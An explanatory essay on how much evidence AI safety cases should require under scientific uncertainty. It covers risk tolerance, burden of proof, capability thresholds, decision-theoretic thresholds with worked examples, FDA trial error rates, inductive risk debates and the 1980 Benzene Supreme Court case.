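# How much evidence should a safety case need when the science is unsettled?

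## What is a safety case, and what is a standard of evidence?

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and researchers and companies now want to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. A standard of evidence is a rule about how well supported a claim must be before someone may act on it. Readers of a safety case need such a rule to judge whether the argument is good enough, but it is hard to choose one when tests are inconclusive and experts disagree about what the results mean.

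Suppose a developer has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. The model passes most of the developer's quick biology tests, but nobody has shown whether it would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a similar situation in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It reported that it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from a given model was low, but that the quick tests did not support a strong argument that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

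### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In the example, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and a second AI system flags suspicious activity to staff. The scope also allows for better prompting and some further training after release. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

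The evidence can be test results, reports from outsiders who tried to misuse the model, expert judgement or forecasts. The argument connects this evidence to the objective by breaking the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and linking evidence to each one. A reviewer can then check whether the claims do imply the objective and whether the evidence for each is good. Test results alone don't provide this structure. Neither does a record showing that the developer followed its own safety policy, because someone still has to explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

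The argument can take different forms. For the biology model, the objective is that its release should not materially help a novice to build a biological weapon. An *inability argument* would be roughly that a novice needs expert help when laboratory work goes wrong, the model cannot give that help, and no cheap improvement after release would change this. The main evidence would be a low score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a *control argument*, the developer accepts that the model could help but relies on safeguards. The claims would be that filters block the dangerous questions, attackers cannot get round the filters without unreasonable effort, and nobody can steal the model and run it without them. The evidence would come mostly from people trying to break the filters and the security around the model.

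If a model scored much higher on the tests, the inability argument would fail but the control argument would still hold. A reliable trick for getting past the filters would defeat only the control argument. Developers can confuse the two arguments if they test a model only with its safeguards on, since a refusal may then look like ignorance. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), lists this among the known failings of developers' reports.

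Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, because the methods for showing it were better established, and they expected this argument to stop working as models improved. For the model in the example, it has stopped working, or nearly so. But the failure of an argument for safety is far from showing that a model is dangerous, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from cases where neither safety nor danger has been shown.

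Safety engineers also object to how AI researchers use the term. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and point out that in such industries the case begins with the design and follows a system through to its retirement. They argue that AI safety cases mostly defend a single decision to deploy, on the ground that tests found nothing wrong. The criticism seems fair for most of the AI literature, although Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the case during training and updating it after release.

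Practice has since moved a little in the engineers' direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning may continue. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and said that the added requirements slowed its releases. A year earlier, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had found that adoption was limited and that the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI was still contested. For now, readers can infer little about the strength of an argument from its being called a safety case.

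### Risk tolerance, standard of evidence and burden of proof

Someone presenting a safety case might say, "We are 95% sure that the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000." People often confuse the level of confidence (95%) with the limit on the risk (1 in 10,000). The sentence also doesn't specify who had to establish the claim.

The 1 in 10,000 is the *risk tolerance*, the amount of expected harm a decision-maker will accept. Changing it to 1 in a million would require a safer system but the same degree of certainty. Science cannot settle this number because it depends on how people weigh harms against benefits. Existing limits differ enormously. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry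 and country.

The 95% is the *standard of evidence*. Raising it to 99% leaves the tolerable risk unchanged but requires better grounds for believing that the system meets it. This matters because the risk could be far above the tolerance if the claim is wrong. Suppose that in the remaining 5% of cases the yearly chance of disaster is really 1 in 10. The overall chance is then at least 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times the stated tolerance. At 99% confidence, on the same assumption, it falls to about 1 in 900. Most of the danger in this example comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong, rather than from the risk it describes.

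A lower risk threshold and a higher required confidence both make approval harder, so decision-makers sometimes tighten one instead of the other. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting a lower risk threshold where estimates are uncertain, to leave a "margin of safety". This can be sensible, but it can also hide the uncertainty. On the assumption above, 60% confidence that the risk is below 1 in a million would be a far weaker assurance than 99% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000.

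The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if neither meets the standard. Suppose that after all the testing, a fair-minded reviewer is 80% sure that the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000, and the standard is 95%. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it has failed, and the model stays unreleased. If a regulator must instead show to the same standard that the model is too risky, the regulator has failed, because the reviewer is only 20% sure of that, and the model is released. With a 95% standard, the burden of proof decides every case in which the reviewer's confidence is between 5% and 95%, which will be many cases when the science is unsettled. A 50% standard would leave almost no cases for the burden of proof to decide.

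Safety cases traditionally place the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe a starting assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for running a single joint project to build very advanced AI, calls the same arrangement "affirmative safety". It also notes that the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, sets no specific risk tolerances. This is a serious omission if developers are to carry the burden of proof, because without a tolerance nobody can say when a developer has done enough.

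### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer can set a rule in advance for when a model needs stronger safeguards, based on either harm or ability. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might, for example, rule out a release that raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through producing a known pathogen.

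Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about than capability thresholds, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found capability thresholds to be the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also describes the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in terms of capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues explain that testing what a model can do is easier than estimating its risk. A risk estimate depends on how many people want to cause harm, how competent they are, and how well society would cope, and there are few past incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know more about the models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. And a company that may release a model only if its risk estimate is low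 has a reason to produce a low estimate.

The drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk. A capable model in a well-defended world may be less dangerous than a weaker one in a badly defended world. Koessler and colleagues add that companies setting these thresholds have tended to ask whether an ability could lead to catastrophe without asking how likely that is, which can make the thresholds too strict. They propose starting with a tolerable level of risk, tracing the steps by which a model might contribute to harm, and setting the capability threshold where the estimated risk would become too high. Companies would then use capability tests to guide day-to-day decisions.

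This division of labour assumes that capability tests give fairly clear answers. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues described test results as significantly less uncertain than risk estimates, and that may still be true. By 2026, however, Anthropic had found its own capability levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but it could not show that they had passed it. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but measuring it still requires a standard of evidence.

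### What makes the science unsettled

A test result can be uncertain for several reasons, which call for different responses. One reason is chance. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the test has 48 questions, its score will typically land about seven percentage points above or below 60% through luck alone. With 4,800 questions, the figure would be about 0.7 points. Statisticians know how to calculate and reduce this kind of error, so experts have little to argue about, and the error doesn't make the science unsettled.

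Lack of knowledge is harder to deal with. A developer may know a model's score almost exactly and still not know whether people who score well on written questions about laboratory work can do the work, or whether the test covers the techniques a weapon-maker would need. Running the same test another thousand times will not answer either question. Only a different kind of study could, and for some questions, such as how a future model will behave in circumstances nobody has thought of, it is not obvious what that study would be.

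Experts may also disagree after seeing the same results, often because knowledge is missing. If one competent reviewer is 97% sure that a model is below a threshold and another is 60% sure, the decision-maker cannot apply a rule that requires 95% confidence until someone decides whose confidence counts. Buhl and colleagues report that experts already disagree about how much assurance current methods provide, and they expect the disagreement to grow. Some disputes that seem scientific are about risk tolerance. Two people can accept the same estimate but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, and more data would not resolve that.

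In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues separate some of these matters. They ask developers to give error measures and the number of test runs, acknowledge where a test may not match the real threat, and describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean. A report that gave narrow error bars but didn't address the other two points could look precise while leaving out the main doubts.

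### Rule-out and rule-in standards

A decision made on uncertain evidence can err through *over-caution*, restricting something that would have been safe, or *under-caution*, permitting something that turns out to be dangerous. With capability thresholds, the choice between these errors depends largely on what a developer does when it cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Under a *rule-out standard*, the safeguards apply unless the evidence shows that the model has not reached the threshold, while under a *rule-in standard*, they apply only once the evidence shows that it has.

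McCaslin and colleagues use similar words for test scores, and their worked example shows that a test can give stronger evidence against a capability than for it. In the example, novices with some scientific training score 60% on an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is probably easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability, and the developer may take this as strong evidence for ruling the dangerous capability out. A score above 60%, even a perfect one, is only minor evidence that the model has the ability. It would not rule the capability in, and the developer must test further.

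If a model scores 75% and there is no time for a better test, a developer with a rule-out standard applies the safeguards and a developer with a rule-in standard does not, even though both have read the result correctly. The rule-out standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to omit the safeguards. It will sometimes impose them on a harmless model, while the rule-in standard will sometimes leave a dangerous model without them. Both still need a standard of evidence in the narrower sense of how confident the developer must be, because "the evidence shows" could mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain. A rule-out standard that required only 51% confidence would not be very cautious.

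When Anthropic was unsure whether its own models needed safeguards, it applied them. It then found that the same uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A company can adopt a rule-out standard for its own models because it is uncertain about the danger, but it will have trouble persuading anyone who wants the danger demonstrated before acting.

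## How do the costs of the two mistakes set the standard?

Anyone who requires 95% confidence before a release, or 51%, should be able to explain why they chose that number. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to set the threshold based on how bad each mistake would be. The worse it would be to permit a dangerous system, compared with banning a safe one, the less evidence of danger a decision-maker should need before restricting a system.

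### The basic rule

Take a regulator who has only two choices, to permit a system or to ban it. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* the loss if the regulator permits it and it is dangerous, and *B* the benefit that people miss if the regulator bans it and it was safe. Correct decisions cost nothing. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss, which is *pL* for permitting the system and (1 − *p*)*B* for banning it. A ban is the better choice when

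*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *L* is 1,000 and *B* is 100, the threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The regulator should ban the system at a 10% chance of danger and permit it at 8%. To win approval, the developer's safety case would have to make the regulator at least 90.9% confident that the system is safe. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so losses of 10 and 1 would give the same threshold. Equal losses would give a threshold of 50%, and an *L* 100 times as large as *B* would give about 1%.

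Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. The medical paper *The threshold model revisited* sets it out with four outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not receive the treatment. In these terms, *L* is how much worse it is to permit a dangerous system than to ban it. Such a system may also do considerable good, which an estimate of *L* should subtract. The paper also distinguishes cases where the probabilities and the values are independent from cases where they are not. They may well be dependent for AI, because the models most likely to be dangerous are also the most capable, and banning one of those by mistake would forgo the largest benefits.

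The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the rule to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes on his article, says jurors should convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the formula above with Dg for *L* and Di for *B*. Jurors who think it ten times worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one should need 90.9% confidence in guilt. This threshold is high because wrongly restricting a person is the worse mistake in court, whereas the threshold in the AI example is low because wrongly restricting a system is the lesser mistake there.

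Kaplan thought the threshold should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Larry Laudan later proposed a lower standard of proof, roughly 70%, for people with records of serious crime, arguing that acquitting them by mistake does more harm. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, accepts that this follows from Kaplan's reasoning but objects to the results. A juror who starts out 80% sure that such a defendant is guilty could convict even when the evidence points towards innocence. Police would also have a stronger incentive to blame past offenders for unsolved crimes, which would change who stood trial.

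Both problems can arise with AI. Suppose a regulator is initially 20% sure that a model is dangerous and bans anything above 9.1%. The model passes a test that a safe model is twice as likely to pass as a dangerous one. The regulator's estimate falls only to 11%, so the model stays banned even though the only new evidence was reassuring. This is less troubling than a wrongful conviction, since nobody goes to prison, but the decision depends heavily on the starting estimate. A threshold also changes developers' incentives, affecting which models they build and which tests they run. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe (1971) argued more broadly that people greatly exaggerate the usefulness of mathematical methods in court and that these methods conflict with other values a trial should respect. His point about values seems weaker for licensing a product than for punishing a person.

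### A cheap safeguard changes the threshold

Regulators and developers usually have more than two options. In the example, a third option is to release the system with a safeguard, such as a filter on dangerous questions. The safeguard adds a loss of 1 whether or not the system is dangerous, and removes 90% of the harm if it is. The expected loss is then 1 + 100*p* for release with the safeguard, 1,000*p* for release without it, and 100(1 − *p*) for a ban.

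| Chance that the system is dangerous | Release without safeguard | Release with safeguard | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 99.95 |
| 5% | 50 | 6 | 95 |
| 60% | 600 | 61 | 40 |

The safeguard beats doing nothing when 1 + 100*p* is less than 1,000*p*, or when *p* is above 1/900 (0.11%). A ban beats the safeguard only when 100(1 − *p*) is less than 1 + 100*p*, or when *p* is above 49.5%. Before the safeguard existed, the regulator should have banned the system at any probability above 9.1%. A ban now requires more than five times that probability, even though the harm is just as large and the evidence just as strong, because the safeguard gives the regulator a better option.

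How much evidence of danger is enough depends on the action being considered and the alternatives to it. In this example, the developer should leave out the safeguard only if it is at least 99.89% sure that the system is safe, which is a very demanding rule-out standard. A ban requires danger to be about as likely as not. A developer can consistently apply both standards. This may partly explain why uncertainty was reason enough for Anthropic to protect its own models but gave it only a weak case for more burdensome action by others.

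The result depends heavily on how well the safeguard works. If it removes only half the harm, a ban becomes the better choice above 16.5%. A developer that wants to avoid a ban therefore needs good evidence about its safeguards as well as its model.

### What is a test worth?

Decision-makers can also postpone the choice and find out more. If the earlier regulator, who could only permit or ban the system, puts the chance of danger at 5%, permitting it has an expected loss of 50 and banning it 95. Without further information, the regulator should permit it. But a test might be available that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The regulator would then ban the system if the test flags it and permit it otherwise.

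Two kinds of mistake remain. The probability that the system is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the expected loss. The probability that the system is safe and the test flags it is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, which adds 0.095 × 100 = 9.5. The total expected loss is 19.5 instead of 50, so the test is worth running as long as the test itself and the delay it causes add less than 30.5.

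The test is valuable because its result can change the decision. A flag raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 30%, above the 9.1% threshold, and a clean result lowers it to about 1.2%, below the threshold. If the regulator had started with an estimate of 0.5%, even a flag would have left it below 4%, too low to change the decision. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculate a lower threshold, below which a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between them. For the AI test, this range runs from about 2.5% to 28% if the test and the delay together cost 10.

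The safeguard changes this calculation as well. At a 5% chance of danger, the developer should release the system with the safeguard, for an expected loss of 6. It should do the same if the test flags the system, which raises the chance to 30%, or returns a clean result, which lowers it to 1.2%. The test therefore has no value, however accurate it may look compared with other tests, because neither result would change what the developer does. People often respond to uncertainty about AI by calling for more evaluation, but this makes sense only if they can name a result that would change what they do. The result also has to arrive before newer models overtake the tested one, as they did during Anthropic's laboratory trial.

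### When a mistake cannot be undone

Waiting for information is worth more if a release cannot be reversed. Suppose the losses in the example are spread evenly over ten years, so that a dangerous system does 100 of harm each year and a safe one does 10 of good. Suppose also that everyone will know after one year whether the system is dangerous. A company that offers a model only through its own website can withdraw it then. Releasing now risks one year of harm, 100*p*, while waiting forgoes one year of benefit, 10(1 − *p*). Waiting is better if *p* is above 9.1%, the same threshold as before.

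Another company plans to publish its model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. It cannot retrieve the copies later, so releasing now risks all ten years of harm, an expected loss of 1,000*p*. The expected loss from waiting is still only 10(1 − *p*), so the threshold for waiting drops to about 1%. At a 5% chance of danger, this company should wait, although the company with the website should release its model.

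Irreversibility has this effect only because the companies expect to learn something. If they expected to learn nothing, each would be choosing between ten years of release and ten years without release, and the threshold would be 9.1% for both. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the effect in 1974 for developments that permanently destroy a natural environment. Someone who makes an irreversible choice gives up the chance to use later information, and economists call the value of keeping that chance an *option value*.

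*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) uses a similar idea to give the precautionary principle an economic interpretation. In its model, people consume a good that may do damage in the future, while scientific progress gradually reveals how severe the damage will be. The prospect of learning can justify earlier prevention, but not always, because people who expect to learn in time to respond may have less reason to hold back today. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) examines the conditions under which precaution makes economic sense. *Option Value and Precaution*, also by Gollier and Treich, argues that irreversibility favours caution, but that the overall case for caution has a "weak economic basis" because other effects can work against it, such as a willingness to transfer more wealth when the future looks more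 uncertain.

Delay can also do permanent harm. If a medical model would have saved lives during the year of waiting, those deaths can't be undone. The calculation for the company publishing weights assumes that a year's delay loses only 10 in benefit, and the result would be different if the delay meant losing most of the benefit for good.

Waiting also doesn't always bring knowledge. Some problems show up only when many people use a system in ways its developer did not foresee, and a regulator who bans the system will learn nothing about them. In such cases, a limited release can serve as the test. Suppose the limited release could do at most 2% of the full harm and would reveal danger as reliably as the test in the earlier example. At a 5% chance of danger, the expected loss would be about 20, compared with 50 for a full release.

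Drug regulators face a similar difficulty, since a medicine may perform differently in ordinary practice than in a trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) mentions proposals for staggered approval and adaptive licensing, which replace a single yes-or-no decision with several steps, and reports that the European Medicines Agency was pursuing the idea. For AI, approval in steps works best where harm grows with the number of users and becomes visible early. It works badly for the biology model, because a single malicious user could cause the whole loss, and a small group of vetted users would reveal little about what such a person might do.

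### Error rates in drug trials

Montazerhodjat and Lo studied how strong the evidence from a clinical trial should be before the FDA, the American drug regulator, approves a drug. Their study is the most detailed attempt to derive a standard of evidence from the costs of error in an existing system of regulation. By convention, a trial's designers accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will be approved, and choose enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that medicine took these figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences from denying patients a good drug.

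In their model a drug either works or is useless and has side effects, and each possibility has a probability of 50% before the trial. A trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo, or the existing treatment, to another *n*. Approving a useless drug costs *c*₁ for each of the *N* people with the disease, and rejecting a good one costs *c*₂ for each. The trial also has a cost. If the drug is useless, *n* patients suffer its side effects without benefit. If it works, a larger trial delays its arrival for everyone else, and the model sets the cost of this delay at 0.004% of the total cost of rejecting the drug for each patient per group. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group therefore costs 4% as much as rejecting a good drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo then find the number of patients and the cut-off for approval that minimize the expected cost.

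They take the costs from a large study of disease in the United States in 2010. The severity of a disease, *c*₂, is the number of deaths plus the years that people lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives a *c*₁ of 0.07, which they use for every drug. These are some of their results for 25 leading causes of death:

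| Disease | Severity | Best rate of approving useless drugs | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The conventional 2.5% threshold is about right for HIV/AIDS, far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. The published version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the main conclusion did not change.

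These error rates follow from the same rule as the threshold for a ban. Given the costs of the two mistakes for pancreatic cancer, approving a drug is the better choice whenever the probability that it works exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%. For prostate cancer the threshold is a little under 60%. It is higher because a patient with a manageable illness may lose much more by trying a drug that fails than a patient who will soon die without treatment.

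The study's model has two important simplifications. It uses one figure for the side effects of every drug and allows only one size of benefit for drugs that work. Regulators also still use error rates as a starting point. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the agency's guidance on trials that combine new data with prior probabilities lists calibration to the rate of false approvals as its first approach to design. Even so, the study makes a strong case against applying one standard of evidence to every product. By the same reasoning, a regulator should demand more confidence in the safety of an AI model that could help a novice build a weapon than in one whose worst failure would be a rude answer.

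### Should scientists weigh these costs at all?

A statistician who chooses an error rate in this way is weighing deaths from disease against deaths from side effects. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether that is a scientist's job. They call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence *inductive risk*.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their work. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner argued that we should want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also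 wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the claim that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses but report how probable they are and leave the decision to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A probability of safety that would justify vaccinating pet monkeys might be too low for vaccinating children, and nothing in the hypothesis settles who will receive the vaccine. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to every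 use wouldn't help, since it would be too strict for the less serious ones. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and so has made the same sort of judgement one step earlier. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he admitted that the objection was weighty. He also conceded that his picture doesn't much resemble ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

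Heather Douglas revived the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by examining the choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists had to decide which slides of rat livers showed tumours, and they disagreed about some borderline slides. A pathologist who tends to count doubtful slides as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than one who tends to dismiss them. Such choices determine the data later used to calculate a probability, so leaving the final decision to a regulator doesn't remove them.

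The dispute continues. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* defends a position close to Douglas's, arguing that scientists weigh the consequences of error in all science, including research with no bearing on policy, and even when formulating the evidence. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that neither Douglas nor her ally Torsten Wilholt has refuted Jeffrey. It also defends the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection that only decisions about how to act require value judgements, and that scientists as such need to decide only what to believe.

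For AI testing, Jeffrey gives better advice about the final report, and Douglas better explains how testers arrive at it. A tester who thinks a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous could describe it as "not dangerous". With the losses used above, that verdict would be harmless to someone considering a ban, because 5% is well below the 49.5% threshold for a ban. It would badly mislead someone considering whether to leave out the safeguard, because the threshold for that decision is only 0.11%. Reporting the 5% would serve both. But the 5% may itself depend on whether graders counted a half-correct laboratory protocol as useful help. Testers can partly address this by reporting how many answers were borderline and how far the estimate would move if they had graded those answers the other way.

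### Where would the numbers come from?

Montazerhodjat and Lo could use national health statistics to estimate the harm from each mistake, and their evidence came from clinical trials with calculable error rates. They still had to choose a starting probability that a drug works, and the results were very sensitive to it. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working before the trial instead of 50%, the share of ineffective drugs that the best standard would approve rises from 27.9% to 51.2%.

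For frontier AI the starting probability is much less certain than that. The two reviewers discussed earlier were 97% and 60% sure that a model was below a capability threshold. If being above it means being dangerous, they put *p* at 3% and 40%. When the only options are to permit or ban the model, by the formula one should permit it and the other should ban it, so the formula doesn't help resolve their disagreement. If the safeguard that removes 90% of the harm is available, both should choose it despite disagreeing on *p*. But with a safeguard that removes only half of the harm, their choices differ again, and a safeguard's effectiveness may be as uncertain as the model's danger.

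The formula is still useful for working backwards from a standard to the costs that would justify it. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for a conventional trial with a 2.5% rate of false approvals and a 90% chance of approving a good drug. They found that this design would be best for a disease of severity 0.02, milder than any of the 25 on their list. Similarly, someone who wants 95% confidence that a model is dangerous before banning it is treating banning a safe model as 19 times worse than releasing a dangerous one. They may not believe this, and seeing the figure could lead them to reconsider.

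Working backwards cannot supply the true value of *L*, though, and estimates of it for the worst harms may differ by factors of thousands. If *L* is 1 million instead of 1,000, with *B* still at 100, the threshold for a ban falls from 9.1% to 0.01%. It is hard to see what test could distinguish a 0.005% chance of catastrophe from a 0.05% chance, yet only the second would justify a ban. Raising *L* further brings the threshold so close to zero that any suspicion would justify one. Jeffrey noted that the leading statisticians of his day thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified, and some of them developed decision rules that use no probabilities. A regulator who keeps to the cost-based rule still has to estimate *p*, and the larger the possible harm, the smaller and less reliable the probabilities on which the decision depends.

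## When is "more likely than not" enough?

Civil courts routinely decide disputes on incomplete evidence, usually without estimating how much harm a mistake would do. They use the *balance of probabilities*, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The person bringing the case wins if the claim is more likely true than false. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) describe this in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* as the standard for civil claims in the United States, the United Kingdom and virtually every other common-law country.

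Courts require stronger evidence when the consequences for a person are worse than having to pay money. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence before they end a parent's rights over a child or confine someone to a psychiatric hospital, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Neither standard has an official number, but lawyers often put the first at about 75% and the second at 90% or more. By the threshold formula, 75% suits a decision where acting wrongly is three times as bad as wrongly failing to act.

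In civil cases, British judges have refused to make this kind of adjustment. Lloyd and colleagues quote a 2008 ruling by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, that the seriousness of the consequences should make no difference to the standard of proof. This keeps the law predictable, but it is the opposite of setting the standard by how much harm a mistake would cause.

### Fewest mistakes or smallest losses?

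Suppose a court hears 100 disputes, and in each one the claimant has a 70% chance of being right. If the court decides on the balance of probabilities, every claimant wins and it can expect to be wrong 30 times. If it demands 75% confidence, every claimant loses and it can expect to be wrong 70 times. As long as the court's probabilities are accurate, siding with the more likely account gives it the smallest chance of error in each case, so no other standard produces fewer mistakes on average.

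Counting mistakes makes sense if they all do about the same harm. In a dispute over $10,000, wrongly making the defendant pay does roughly as much harm as wrongly denying the claimant the money. If wrongly finding for the claimant were four times as harmful, the 30 mistakes would do 120 units of harm and the 70 mistakes only 70. The stricter standard would then be better, even though it more than doubled the number of mistakes.

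With AI, the imbalance is reversed. Suppose, as above, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 and banning a safe one causes a loss of 100. If 100 models each have a 40% chance of being dangerous, a regulator who follows the balance of probabilities releases them all, with 40 expected mistakes and an expected loss of 40,000. Banning them all would lead to 60 expected mistakes but an expected loss of only 6,000.

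### The Benzene case

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much evidence a safety regulator needs before it acts. The case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, concerned benzene, a chemical used to make fuels, solvents and detergents. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

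OSHA had good evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but it came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm. A study of two Ohio factories found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia. The report OSHA received wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been below 15 ppm, but OSHA later accepted that the study did not show harm at such levels.

That left one study of low exposures, by the Dow Chemical Company. Among 594 workers it found three deaths from leukaemia, where 0.2 would have been expected, and none of the three men seemed to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm of benzene. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in such a group only about once in 900 times. But all three had probably worked with other chemicals that may cause cancer, and Dow's researchers had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposure. They concluded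 that the study did not prove a link.

OSHA's policy was to assume that a cancer-causing chemical had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It did not try to show that 10 ppm was dangerous. This policy resembles a rule-out standard, with the burden of proof on industry. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate, saying that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely.

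OSHA estimated that the new limit would require employers to spend $266 million on equipment, around $200 million on first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that, to reduce the exposure of 35,000 people. The cost per protected worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing, where most of the 35,000 worked, to $82,000 in the part of the oil industry that produced benzene. If the standard of evidence had depended on the consequences of error, OSHA could have acted on weaker evidence in the rubber factories than in the refineries.

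The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, held that the law required OSHA to find a "significant" risk before setting a limit, because a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. He added that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presented such a risk. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so the best-known judicial statement that a safety regulator must prove risk on the balance of probabilities never had a majority. Justice Powell agreed that a significant risk was necessary but also wanted the costs to be reasonable in relation to the benefits. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought that Congress had unlawfully left the choice of safety level to the agency. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accused Stevens's group of ignoring the plain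 meaning of the law.

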